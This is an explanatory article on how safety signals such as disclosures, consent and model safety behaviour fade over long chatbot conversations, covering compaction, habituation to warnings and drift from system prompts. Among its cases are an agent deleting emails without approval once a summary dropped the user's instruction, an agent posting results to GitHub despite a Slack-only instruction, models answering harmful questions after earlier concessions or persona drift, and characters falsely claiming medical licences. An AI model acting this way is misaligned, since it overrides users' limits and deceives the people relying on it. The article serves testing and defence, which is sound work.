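# How Safety Signals Fade over Long Chatbot Conversations, and How to Test and Maintain Them

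## What is set at the start of a chat and how it can be lost

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. People use them for search, coding, schoolwork, company, and advice about health or relationships. Conversations can last anywhere from two or three exchanges to months.

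Much of what protects a user in a long chatbot conversation is set at the start. The service tells the user that an AI writes the replies. The user accepts some terms about data and forms a first idea of what the system can do. The company running the service (the operator) also gives the model instructions about how to behave, which the user doesn't see. These are all "safety signals", meaning anything set early in a conversation that protects the user later. Conversation length is counted in turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. A user at turn 200 needs these protections at least as much as at turn 1, but may no longer have them.

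### How a model reads a conversation

Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the chat model the conversation so far, ending with the new message. The model writes its reply from that text and keeps no memory between replies. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes a similar arrangement for the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine. The model received the user's message, the recent conversation, some search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's word for what is usually called a system prompt. A system prompt is the operator's instructions, placed before the conversation and normally unseen by the user.

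The context window is the text a model can read when it writes its next reply. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens. The system prompt, the messages and the reply all count toward that limit.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, assembled long test histories from real ChatGPT logs, with an average of about 390 tokens per turn. At that rate, a chat would reach roughly 79,000 tokens by turn 200, which fits easily into a million-token window. A 500-token system prompt would still be there word for word, but its share of the model's input would have fallen from more than half at turn 1 to about 0.6%. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect developers call context rot.

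Other products can hold far less of a conversation. Storychat, an app for chatting with invented characters, lists a base memory of 8K for free users and 16K to 64K for paying ones. If those figures count tokens, as they usually do, the free tier holds about 20 turns.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, a service can drop the oldest messages first, which is where users tend to set things up. Or it can use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, the company's consumer app does this automatically for many paying users and keeps the full chat history for Claude to consult. So a user who scrolls up may see the whole exchange while the model is working mainly from a summary.

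### Four signals and three ways to lose them

Four kinds of safety signal are worth separating because different parties hold them. A disclosure is a statement to the user about the system, such as that it is an AI, can be wrong, or stores what the user writes. Consent is the user's agreement, most often to the storage and use of their data. User understanding is a correct picture of the system, such as knowing that a companion character cannot phone anyone for help. The model's safety behavior is the refusals, referrals and limits that come from its training, the system prompt, or an earlier user instruction.

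A disclosure made to the user can also fail on the model's side. If a character tells the user at turn 1 that it is an AI and at turn 150 that it is a nurse, the first statement has lost most of its value. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* reports that Pennsylvania is suing the companion app Character.AI after characters on it claimed to be licensed medical professionals. Consent has a different weakness, since people agree to what they have in mind at the time. Someone who agreed to have the chat stored while asking for recipes may have described a psychiatric diagnosis by turn 200.

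Any of these signals can be lost in three ways. The user may stop noticing it or forget it, even while it is still in plain view. One reason is habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. The model may stop acting on it even though the text is still in the context window, as happens in persona drift, where the model gradually moves away from the character or instructions it was given. Or the text may scroll off the user's screen or drop out of the context window.

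A well-known case of lost text involved an agent, a model that can take actions through software. In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) identifies as Meta's AI alignment director, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete but do nothing until told. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, her large inbox triggered compaction, the summary omitted her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

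Wang and colleagues then staged the same situation 100 times with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward it deleted emails without approval in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it, for a total of 30. Losing the instruction therefore accounted for most of the violations, but not all of them. When the researchers had the user repeat the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions out of 100. Checking that an instruction is in the context window is therefore not enough to show that the model follows it.

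The same team also ran a broader test, in which they planted standing instructions in long histories and then compacted the histories. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions, and they did worst on histories made of ordinary chat. Those histories are somewhat artificial, because the researchers stitched each one together from about 128 separate conversations. A summarizer might reasonably treat a remark from the first conversation as stale, although under the standard wording the instruction applied for the rest of the session. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction of real coding sessions drops instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Summaries are meant to keep a task moving, and a protective instruction is usually not part of the task.

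The planted instructions all came from users during the conversation. An operator's system prompt should be safer, at least on services that work the way Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, where the summary replaces older turns and the system prompt is a separate part of each request. Details that the user and the model established during the chat are most at risk from compaction, such as a topic the user asked to avoid or a warning sign the user mentioned at turn 12.

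### What Microsoft and OpenAI have acknowledged

Microsoft opened Bing's chatbot to testers in February 2023 and found problems with long conversations within a week. *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suspected this happened because long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering and because the model tended to mirror the user's tone.

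Days later Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, said that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages (some 25 turns) and that the context needed clearing at the end of each session. By late March it had raised the session limit to 20 turns, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Microsoft acknowledged in a follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, that internal testing would not typically find long, intricate sessions.

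While Microsoft described problems of tone and helpfulness, OpenAI addressed safety directly in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025). It said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may refer them to a hotline the first time, yet much later in a long exchange give a reply that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happens or after how many turns.

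Later figures suggest improvement but are hard to interpret. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 40-turn test that OpenAI published in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation lengthened, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It did not give the underlying rates, so a 50% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. A 40-turn test also gives little evidence about how a model behaves at turn 200. Morrin notes that harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges, whereas the newer multi-turn tests tend to use five.

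### Fading within a conversation is not decline across versions

A safety signal can also become rarer because a company replaces the model. This is a separate problem from fading, though the two are easy to confuse.

Medical disclaimers are the standard example. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 patient questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% to 0.97% for written questions. For images, the reported share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

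The 2022 figure comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2025 average for images does not fit the paper's own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images, and a plain average over that year's four models comes to about 10%. The definition of a disclaimer matters even more, because it excludes advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) counted such advice and found it in 97% of 908 answers from four models queried in July 2025. So the models were still telling people to see a doctor, even though they had largely stopped saying "I am not a doctor", at least in answer to written questions.

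Neither study measured fading, because every prompt opened a new conversation. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether a model's memory of a user's earlier messages reduces its safety messaging. To measure fading, a tester needs to keep the model version fixed and measure turn 1 first, because a model that gives a disclaimer in 1% of its opening replies has almost no disclaimers to lose by turn 200. In a live product, fading and model changes can also occur in the same conversation. 404 Media reports that Character.AI recently replaced several models with a new set, so a companion conversation that lasts for months may change models partway through.

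### The first task: an inventory

Before building any test, testers should list the safety signals that are supposed to last. For a given companion chatbot, they can find these in its sign-up screens, opening messages and system prompt. For each signal, they should note who must still retain it at turn 200 and what behavior would show that they do. The table below does this for an imagined app whose character chats about the user's day, has limited memory, and runs without human monitoring.

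| Signal set at the start | Who must still hold it at turn 200 | Behavior that shows it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: the character is an AI (some laws now make operators repeat this) | The user and the model | The user, when asked who writes the replies, says that software does. The character says it is an AI when the user sincerely asks, even in the middle of a role-play. |
| Disclosure: replies can be wrong, and the character is not a clinician | The user and the model | The user would check a medicine dose elsewhere. The character claims no license or training. |
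| Consent: the company stores chats and may train models on them | The user and the operator's data systems | The user can say what the company keeps and how to withdraw, and would agree again given what they have written since. The operator's records match the user's choice. |
| Understanding: the character's memory is limited | The user | The user correctly predicts whether the character can recall a detail from turn 3. |
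| Understanding: nobody is watching who could send help | The user | The user correctly describes what would happen if they wrote that they were in danger. |
| Safety behavior: response to suicidal intent | The model | A first mention at turn 200 brings the same referral to a crisis line as the same message at turn 1. |
| Safety behavior: a limit the user set, such as no talk of dieting | The model, and any summary that replaces the early turns | The character avoids dieting when the conversation turns to food. The limit appears in the text the model reads. |

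Rows with two holders need two checks, because either holder can fail on its own. The last column takes the most work. An entry such as "the user is aware that it is an AI" describes a state of mind that nobody can observe, so it needs rewriting until a stranger could mark it yes or no from the transcript or a short questionnaire.

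## Why people stop noticing repeated notices

Users need to keep most of the disclosures in that inventory in mind. Researchers have studied how people come to overlook such notices mainly with security warnings and web advertisements, and much of the work predates today's chatbots. They distinguish several processes that look the same to an observer, who sees only that a person doesn't respond to a notice. The remedies differ, so a tester who finds users ignoring a reminder at turn 150 needs to know which process is responsible.

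### Processes that are easy to confuse

Habituation is involuntary. According to the theory behind most of the warning research, the brain forms a model of a stimulus on first exposure and automatically compares later stimuli with it. The response weakens when they match, but attention returns if something has changed. Habituation often occurs together with habit, but a habit is a learned action, such as clicking "OK" whenever a box appears.

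After a break, the response partly comes back because the memory of the stimulus has faded. Psychologists call this recovery. Habituation can also carry over to a new stimulus that looks like the familiar one, so a person can tune out a warning the first time they see it. This is called generalization.

Fatigue is broader than habituation because a tired person responds less to everything. Researchers distinguish the two by showing the person something completely unfamiliar. Someone who has only habituated will respond to it at full strength.

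Banner blindness is web users' tendency to skip parts of a page that they expect to be irrelevant, such as the places where advertisements usually go. People learn this habit from web pages in general, so they can miss a notice in one of those places the first time it appears. In the "crying wolf" effect, people dismiss warnings because nothing bad has ever followed one.

| Process | Sign that sets it apart | Remedy it suggests |
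|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A notice with a new look gets more attention than the old one did | Show the notice less often, or change its appearance |
| Recovery | The first notice after a break gets more attention than the last one before it | Leave gaps, and place important notices after them |
| Generalization | New notices that resemble routine ones do worse than new notices that don't | Give important notices a look of their own |
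| Fatigue | Even a completely unfamiliar message gets a weak response | Shorten the session or let the user rest |
| Banner blindness | People miss the notice from its first showing | Move it to where the user is already reading |
| Crying wolf | People saw the warning and can say why they dismissed it | Warn only when there is a real risk |

### Attention drops by the second showing

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, repeatedly showed people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the visual processing areas fell sharply at the second showing and kept falling after that. The team also tested polymorphic warnings, which change in appearance each time they are shown. People habituated less to these than to conventional warnings, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

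Those experiments covered single sessions, so they left open whether a night's rest would undo the effect and whether people would tire of the changing designs too. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports in full a five-day version that much of the same group ran next. Fifteen people aged 19 to 29 lay in a scanner at the same time each day for five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They saw 260 images a day for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was. The images included 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 polymorphic ones, each shown four times a day. The polymorphic warnings rotated through four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle, and a zoom. These four had held attention best out of twelve in earlier scans.

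The eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each further showing reduced fixations by about 0.31 for a fixed warning and 0.20 for a polymorphic one, whose design changes, so attention to the polymorphic warning declined about a third more slowly. Across the whole week, it declined only about a fifth more slowly. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier conference paper on the experiment, also describes a steep drop after the second exposure.

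Over four showings in a day, fixations per warning fell by roughly 0.76. People regained about 0.37 overnight, or about half the loss. The brain scans showed recovery on days two to four but no significant recovery on day five. Polymorphic warnings helped by slowing the decline in attention, which recovered no better than it did with fixed warnings.

This evidence is good for explaining how people stop noticing repeated warnings, but weak for showing whether they then act less safely. Fifteen young adults in a scanner had nothing at stake, and ordinary users don't see 260 images in half an hour. Fewer fixations also don't prove that a warning has failed, because people need less time to take in something they recognize and may still do what it advises.

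### People ignored warnings they still understood

The same paper's field study tested behavior. The researchers built an app store and asked students to use it on their own Android phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to download and rank three apps from a new category. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits, including one to delete the user's photos and one to record from the microphone at any time. The students passed a quiz on these before they started, and the instructions warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps. The researchers also told them that the store belonged to someone else, so that the risk would feel real.

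Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part long enough to be counted. Of these, 55 always saw the same notice design, and 47 saw a polymorphic version drawn from 16 designs, with a new set of four every four days. Together they saw 7,248 notices, about 71 each, and 2,695 of those included a request for a forbidden permission.

Across both groups, refusal of the risky apps fell from 87% at the start to 64% at the end. It fell from 87% to 55% in the group that saw the fixed notice, and from 87% to 76% in the group that saw the polymorphic notice.

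The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6.03 on a seven-point scale, against 1.97 for the safe ones. A test of their knowledge alone would have revealed little wrong, even though the fixed-notice group was by then installing almost half of the risky apps. The students had probably stopped reading the notices.

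Another explanation is that participants learned to treat the warnings as false alarms, since nobody who installed a risky app came to any harm. Vance and colleagues answer that this was true of both groups, yet the polymorphic group kept refusing at a high rate. The comparison shows that appearance mattered, but not how much of the decline in both groups came from habituation and how much from a growing sense that the warnings were empty.

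### The adherence curve, worked through

To describe the decline, the researchers fitted a model that predicts the log-odds of refusing a risky app. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a refusal rate of 87% means odds of about 6.7 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. If n is the number of permission notices that a person has seen so far, risky or not, the main coefficients give two lines:

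- Fixed notice: log-odds = 2.082 − 0.027n
- Polymorphic notice: log-odds = 2.320 − 0.012n

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts the log-odds to a probability. At n = 70, about where the average participant finished, the log-odds for the fixed notice are 2.082 − 1.890 = 0.192, or a 55% probability of refusing. For the polymorphic notice, they are 2.320 − 0.840 = 1.480, or 81%. The odds of refusing halve about every 26 notices with the fixed design and about every 58 with the polymorphic one.

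| Notices seen | Fixed | Polymorphic | Polymorphic, same starting point as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 91% | 89% |
| 20 | 82% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 | 73% | 86% | 83% |
| 70 | 55% | 81% | 78% |

The last column shows predictions without the polymorphic line's higher starting point. That difference of 0.238 is not statistically significant, and because people were assigned at random, there is no strong reason to expect a gap before they have seen any repeats. With the difference removed, the model predicts 78% at n = 70, closer to the 76% the researchers observed.

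The two lines also leave out recovery after a break. When a risky notice followed a break of a day or more, the model adds 0.787 to the log-odds of refusal. At n = 70, that would raise the refusal rate for risky apps with a fixed notice from 55% to about 73%. This estimate is uncertain because it meets the usual significance threshold only on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in just the predicted direction.

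The lines also don't show how much people differ. The number of notices, the design and the breaks together explained about 10% of the variation in refusals. Adding differences between participants raised this to about 35%. An average of 55% can therefore include both people who still refuse nearly everything and people who have stopped reading altogether.

The model also treats every notice as lowering the log-odds by the same amount, but in the scanner studies, attention fell most at the second showing. Attention may drop early while behavior changes slowly, or behavior may also change early in a way the straight line doesn't show. Extending the line is even riskier, because the average participant saw only 71 notices. At n = 200, for example, the model predicts refusal below 4% with the fixed notice. Because n counts notices, testers should not substitute a turn number for it.

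### Routine messages can wear out a new warning

The app-store participants tuned out a notice they had seen many times. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, asked whether people also tune out new warnings that look like something familiar. They recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs, with ten seconds per picture and a bonus that shrank with each mistake. After each picture, a small box showed the person's score, and they had to click "continue" to go on.

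A different message replaced the score box once for each participant. Half of the participants saw it after the first picture, before they had seen any score boxes. The rest saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14. Each person saw one of five messages. A request to share the user's location looked most like the score box, followed by a request to install a browser add-on. A prompt to save a program file and a prompt to open a spreadsheet containing macros, which are small programs that attackers often use to spread malware, both looked quite different from it. The fifth message was a picture of a yellow duck.

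People were more likely to accept the location request if they had first dismissed 14 score boxes. Acceptance rose from about 25% to 46%, an odds ratio of 2.60. For the add-on request, it rose from about 25% to 39%, an odds ratio of 1.95. The evidence for this second increase is weaker, because it is significant only on a one-tailed test and its confidence interval includes an odds ratio of 1, meaning no effect.

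Click-through did not increase for either of the two dissimilar prompts. For the program-file prompt, this is only weak evidence against carry-over. About 3% of people clicked through it at either position, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 7.34, so the experiment could have missed a large change. People also responded to this prompt about half a second faster at position fifteen. The paper treats this as no change, but the p-value in its table is 0.021. Some carry-over to dissimilar messages therefore remains possible.

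The duck was the check for fatigue. Response times to the location request fell from about 4.2 seconds at the first position to 3.1 at the fifteenth. For the duck they fell only from 4.2 to 4.0, which was not a significant difference, so general tiredness doesn't explain the result. Vance and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as participants becoming absorbed in the sorting or learning where to click.

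Software companies usually want all their messages to share one style. But this experiment suggests that if a product's safety notice looks like its routine notices, users may be habituated to it before it first appears.

### Places where people do not look

Benway and Lane (1998) coined the term "banner blindness". They asked people to find information on a website where a prominent banner offered the quickest route, and most people didn't use it. In a second experiment, 55 out of 71 people failed to recognize banners that could have helped them. Benway's thesis, *Banner blindness*, extended the finding to small plain-text banners that looked nothing like advertisements. Animation didn't help, and grouping the banner more closely with the page's links helped only slightly. But people chose an item in a list of search results more often, and faster, when it had a brightly colored background.

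An eye tracker can show whether people looked at a banner and ignored it or never looked at all, which clicks and memory tests can't. Burke, Hornof and colleagues (2005) used one in *High-Cost Banner Blindness*, where 24 students searched a page for a particular news headline while two banners were on the screen, one always at the top and the other in a random row among the headlines. The students looked directly at a banner in only 11.7% of trials. They looked at the fixed banner about half as often as the one that moved around.

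In a surprise memory test afterward, the students said they recognized 20.1% of the banners they had been shown and 20.2% of banners they had never seen, which is no better than guessing. They remembered animated banners less well than still ones. But when students were looking for an exact headline, advertisements added about 0.14 seconds to a two-second search, compared with plain gray rectangles. So a notice can slow people down slightly without informing them.

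People's goals also affect what they remember. Burke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people browsing freely remembered details from between 3 and 17 times as many advertisements as people who had questions to answer. Even the people browsing freely remembered only one or two of the 16 advertisements they saw.

People overlook text too. Owens, Palmer and Chaparro (2014), in *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness*, asked 54 students to find particular facts on a travel website, some of which appeared only in text advertisements. The students found 88% of the facts in the main content, 56% of those in the advertisements at the top, and 37% of those in the advertisements at the side. Moving the side advertisements from the right of the page to the left, where the menu usually goes, did not solve the problem.

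On the standard layout, however, text blindness declined as the session went on. Eight of the 18 scored tasks had their answers in the advertisements, so students had good reason to start looking there. This decline is the opposite of habituation, which deepens with exposure. People can apparently relearn that part of a screen is worth reading, as long as they keep finding information they need there.

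### What carries over to chat

None of these studies tracked attention to a chatbot notice turn by turn. The closest evidence is a brief remark in a review, *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023). Users of a bot that helped groups make privacy decisions reported becoming habituated to its prompts, although familiarity also made them more confident in using it. Predictions about a chatbot notice therefore have to start from the studied notice it most resembles.

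Many chatbots keep a short reminder under the input box that the AI can make mistakes. It resembles the small plain-text banners that people missed in Benway's experiments, and it never moves, like the top banner that Burke's students rarely looked at. The bottom of the screen may also be a poor place for it. *The influence of banner position and user experience on recall*, an eye-tracking study of visitors to a hotel website, found that they paid less attention to banners in the bottom corners and remembered them less well.

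Chat users look at the input box every time they type, so a line beside it is closer to their attention than most web page banners are. But closer grouping helped only slightly on web pages, so many users will probably miss the line from turn 1 onward. Testers who check only for a decline would then find none and might pass a notice that many users never notice. The adherence curve can't be used here either, because a line that never leaves the screen has no separate showings to count.

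**A caveat in the model's own reply.** The main strength of this notice is its placement in the text the user came to read, which is where Owens's students found 88% of their answers. Its weakness is that it looks like the text around it, and if the same sentence ends every reply, users can learn to stop reading just before it.

The polymorphic notices that worked changed color, symbols and movement. A model can easily vary its wording, but that can't be relied on for the same effect because people easily miss changes of content. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which only 14% of people immediately noticed that the contents of a familiar dialog had changed. It is probably better to put the caveat next to the claim it qualifies, such as a medicine dose, and leave it out elsewhere. That makes it rarer and more useful, and would also reduce any crying-wolf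 effect, but it depends on the model continuing to write the caveat.

A pop-up that interrupts the chat is the closest match to the security-warning studies. With one pop-up every ten turns, a user would have seen 20 by turn 200. After 20 pop-ups, adherence on the curve is 82% for a fixed notice and 86% to 89% for a polymorphic one, so varying the design would help only modestly until the user had seen many more.

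Those percentages are illustrative and shouldn't be used as a forecast. The app-store students had to make a decision with a right answer, and course credit was at stake. A pop-up reminding users that the character is an AI gives them nothing to refuse, so they may tune it out sooner, and testers have to measure what users recall or understand instead. The students also saw about five notices a day, with a night's rest between days. A user who reaches turn 200 in one evening sees 20 pop-ups without that rest, while one who takes three weeks sees the same 20 with many breaks between them.

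People may also stop noticing a notice because they have seen other boxes that look similar, an effect called generalization. If an app has already asked a user 14 times to rate a reply or consider an upgrade, the user may give its first safety reminder much less attention. Designers can force a response, for instance by making the user type something before continuing, but more interruptions can also cause the fatigue familiar from consent dialogs.

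Testers can separate these explanations with a few additions to an ordinary study. They should log turns, reminder showings and breaks separately, and count routine pop-ups along with safety ones. Late in some conversations, they can replace the usual reminder with a message that looks like nothing else in the app, as the duck did. If users respond to that message but skip the reminder, fatigue is an unlikely cause, and changing the reminder's appearance is worth trying. If they respond weakly to both, the session may be too long. Another group should see the reminder for the first time at turn 150. If they miss it too, repetition of the reminder can't be the reason, and testers should check its position on the screen and its resemblance to the app's other messages.

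## Why models move away from their opening instructions

A chat model processes the conversation afresh for each reply, so it can't grow used to an instruction the way people can stop noticing a reminder they have seen too often. If a model usually follows an instruction at turn 1 and usually fails to follow it at turn 150, the difference must come from the text added in between.

Researchers have proposed four ways a conversation could move a model away from its opening instructions. The text added during the conversation may draw attention away from the instructions. It may include earlier lapses that the model then repeats. Its subject may move the model toward a different character. It may also put the model under repeated pressure to agree with the user. All four can operate in the same conversation, but only the loss of attention depends mainly on length. The others depend on what the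 user and the model wrote, so two 200-turn conversations can end very differently.

### Dilution of attention

Attention determines how much each earlier token counts when a model produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, components that each assign a weight to every earlier token. The weights in each head add up to 100%, so as a conversation gets longer, more tokens share the same total.

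If an attention head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, a 500-token system prompt would receive 500 / (500 + 300n) of it after n turns of 300 tokens each. That share would be 62.5% after one turn, 17% after eight, and 0.8% after 200, so most of the loss would come in the first few turns.

Real models spread their attention unevenly. Each attention head scores how well every earlier token matches the text it is processing, then converts the scores into weights. A relevant sentence from turn 1 can therefore outweigh thousands of more recent tokens, so the 0.8% is a poor guide to how likely the model is to follow the prompt.

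The idea that dilution causes drift goes back to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each turn they replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, for example one that detects French. They averaged the results over 200 conversations, with pairs of prompts drawn from a set of 100. Over eight turns, Llama 2 70B followed its own system prompt less and less and gradually began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted within eight turns.

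The team then tracked one attention head in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, over 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly, that share would have fallen smoothly with every new token. The researchers' explanation is that a model's own text stays close to the prompt in its internal representation, while the other party's text brings in new material. They proved a version of this for a simplified model. If they are right, what the user adds reduces attention to the system prompt more than length alone does.

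Li and colleagues call attention decay a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. They measured attention in one head of one model and most of the drift in a different model, and showed only that attention decay and drift happen together. Forcing the model to attend more to the prompt improved its behavior, but that might help regardless of what caused the drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes to Patel and colleagues the related view that these models cannot increase their focus on a task as competing text builds up.

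Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models "were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long runs of such work, and that training could improve this. It gave no figures, and these runs were not chats. In one incident, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the rules of the public benchmark it was working on and posted them to GitHub. OpenAI presents this as excessive persistence rather than forgetting, but it shows how text that a model reads later can compete with its instructions.

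### Precedent

A language model learns to continue text plausibly. If the assistant bent a rule earlier in the transcript, the most plausible continuation may be one in which it bends the rule again.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated 20-turn conversations with three open-weight models. On two sets of risky questions, the models refused about 90% of the time after refusing the previous question, but only 30% to 33% of the time after answering it.

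Much of that gap may have nothing to do with precedent. The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, and a model is likely to treat similar questions alike whatever came before. In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, they held the question fixed and varied only whether the model had refused the previous one. They then measured a gap of about 17 points on one set of questions and 5 on the other, so precedent had an effect, but a much smaller one than the original gap suggested.

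The effect also works in both directions, so a run of refusals makes the next refusal more likely. It fades over time. If only the previous turn mattered, the full gap of nearly 60 points would shrink by a little over 40% each turn, and a single slip would have little influence after five turns. Simhi and colleagues found some extra influence from two and three turns back. The effect mostly disappeared when the topic kept changing.

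*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. It took conversations in which a user revealed a task piece by piece, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across five models and six kinds of task, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset where the researchers also tried replacements as long as the original replies, scores rose by 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, so it was the content of the old replies that had lowered the scores, rather than their length.

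The same team replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates the effect, because the team chose only failed conversations, and on tasks scored as right or wrong, those can only stay the same or improve. The tasks were things like coding, math and summaries, so the study shows that a model's earlier replies can make its later ones worse, but not that they weaken its safeguards.

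In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), some models gave reckless advice on unrelated questions after seeing harmful answers presented as examples to continue, but not after seeing the same answers quoted from a third party. The open models in the study mostly refused to go along even with the examples. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) likewise suggests that safety falls under sustained pressure because earlier concessions reinforce later ones.

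Models that reason before answering may be less affected by their own earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors on a simple repetitive task once their history contains errors of their own. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the earlier paper found this effect at every model size tested, but not when the models used their "thinking" mode. Nobody has shown that reasoning offers the same protection when the earlier errors are concessions on safety.

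### Movement away from the assistant character

A language model can write in the voice of many characters, but developers train it to play a helpful assistant by default. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for that character inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and combined each prompt with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. A second model removed the replies that weren't in character. For each role, they then averaged the first model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it produces text, over the remaining replies. This gave each role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

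The roles differed most along nearly the same direction in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators were at one end, close to the default assistant, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The Assistant Axis is the line from the average of the role-played characters to the default assistant, so a model's position on it shows how assistant-like its current character is.

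Moving a model's activations along this axis changes its behavior. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily took on other identities. Qwen, for example, claimed to have been born in São Paulo when told to act as an economist. Pushing activations toward the assistant end made the models much less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with a villainous role.

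The team ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects to see how a model's position changes during a chat. The models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical conversations about AI. This happened in all three models and with three different models playing the user.

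The difference seems to come from the individual messages. A statistical model that saw only the user's latest message could explain 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the model at the assistant end, and coding chats are stable because nearly every message is a request of this kind. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away.

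Apparent slow drift may partly reflect a conversation gradually becoming more personal. In one example, a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and it began giving unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the normal range, and it refused a question about getting a fake passport in half of the reruns. But user messages also depend on the model's earlier replies, so a model that answers intimately may invite more intimacy.

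*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) also suggests that a conversation's subject affects models' answers more than its history does. The study counted recurring motifs in models' answers during therapy-style and other autobiographical interviews. When every question was put in a fresh conversation, the models still produced 96.4% as much of the pattern as they did with the full history. The history only amplified the pattern, especially in some models.

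A reply's position on the axis moderately predicts how harmful the next answer will be. Lu and colleagues wrote 2,750 opening turns that put Qwen into various roles, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more harmful the answers tended to be. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. Replies at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Further away, harmfulness also depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

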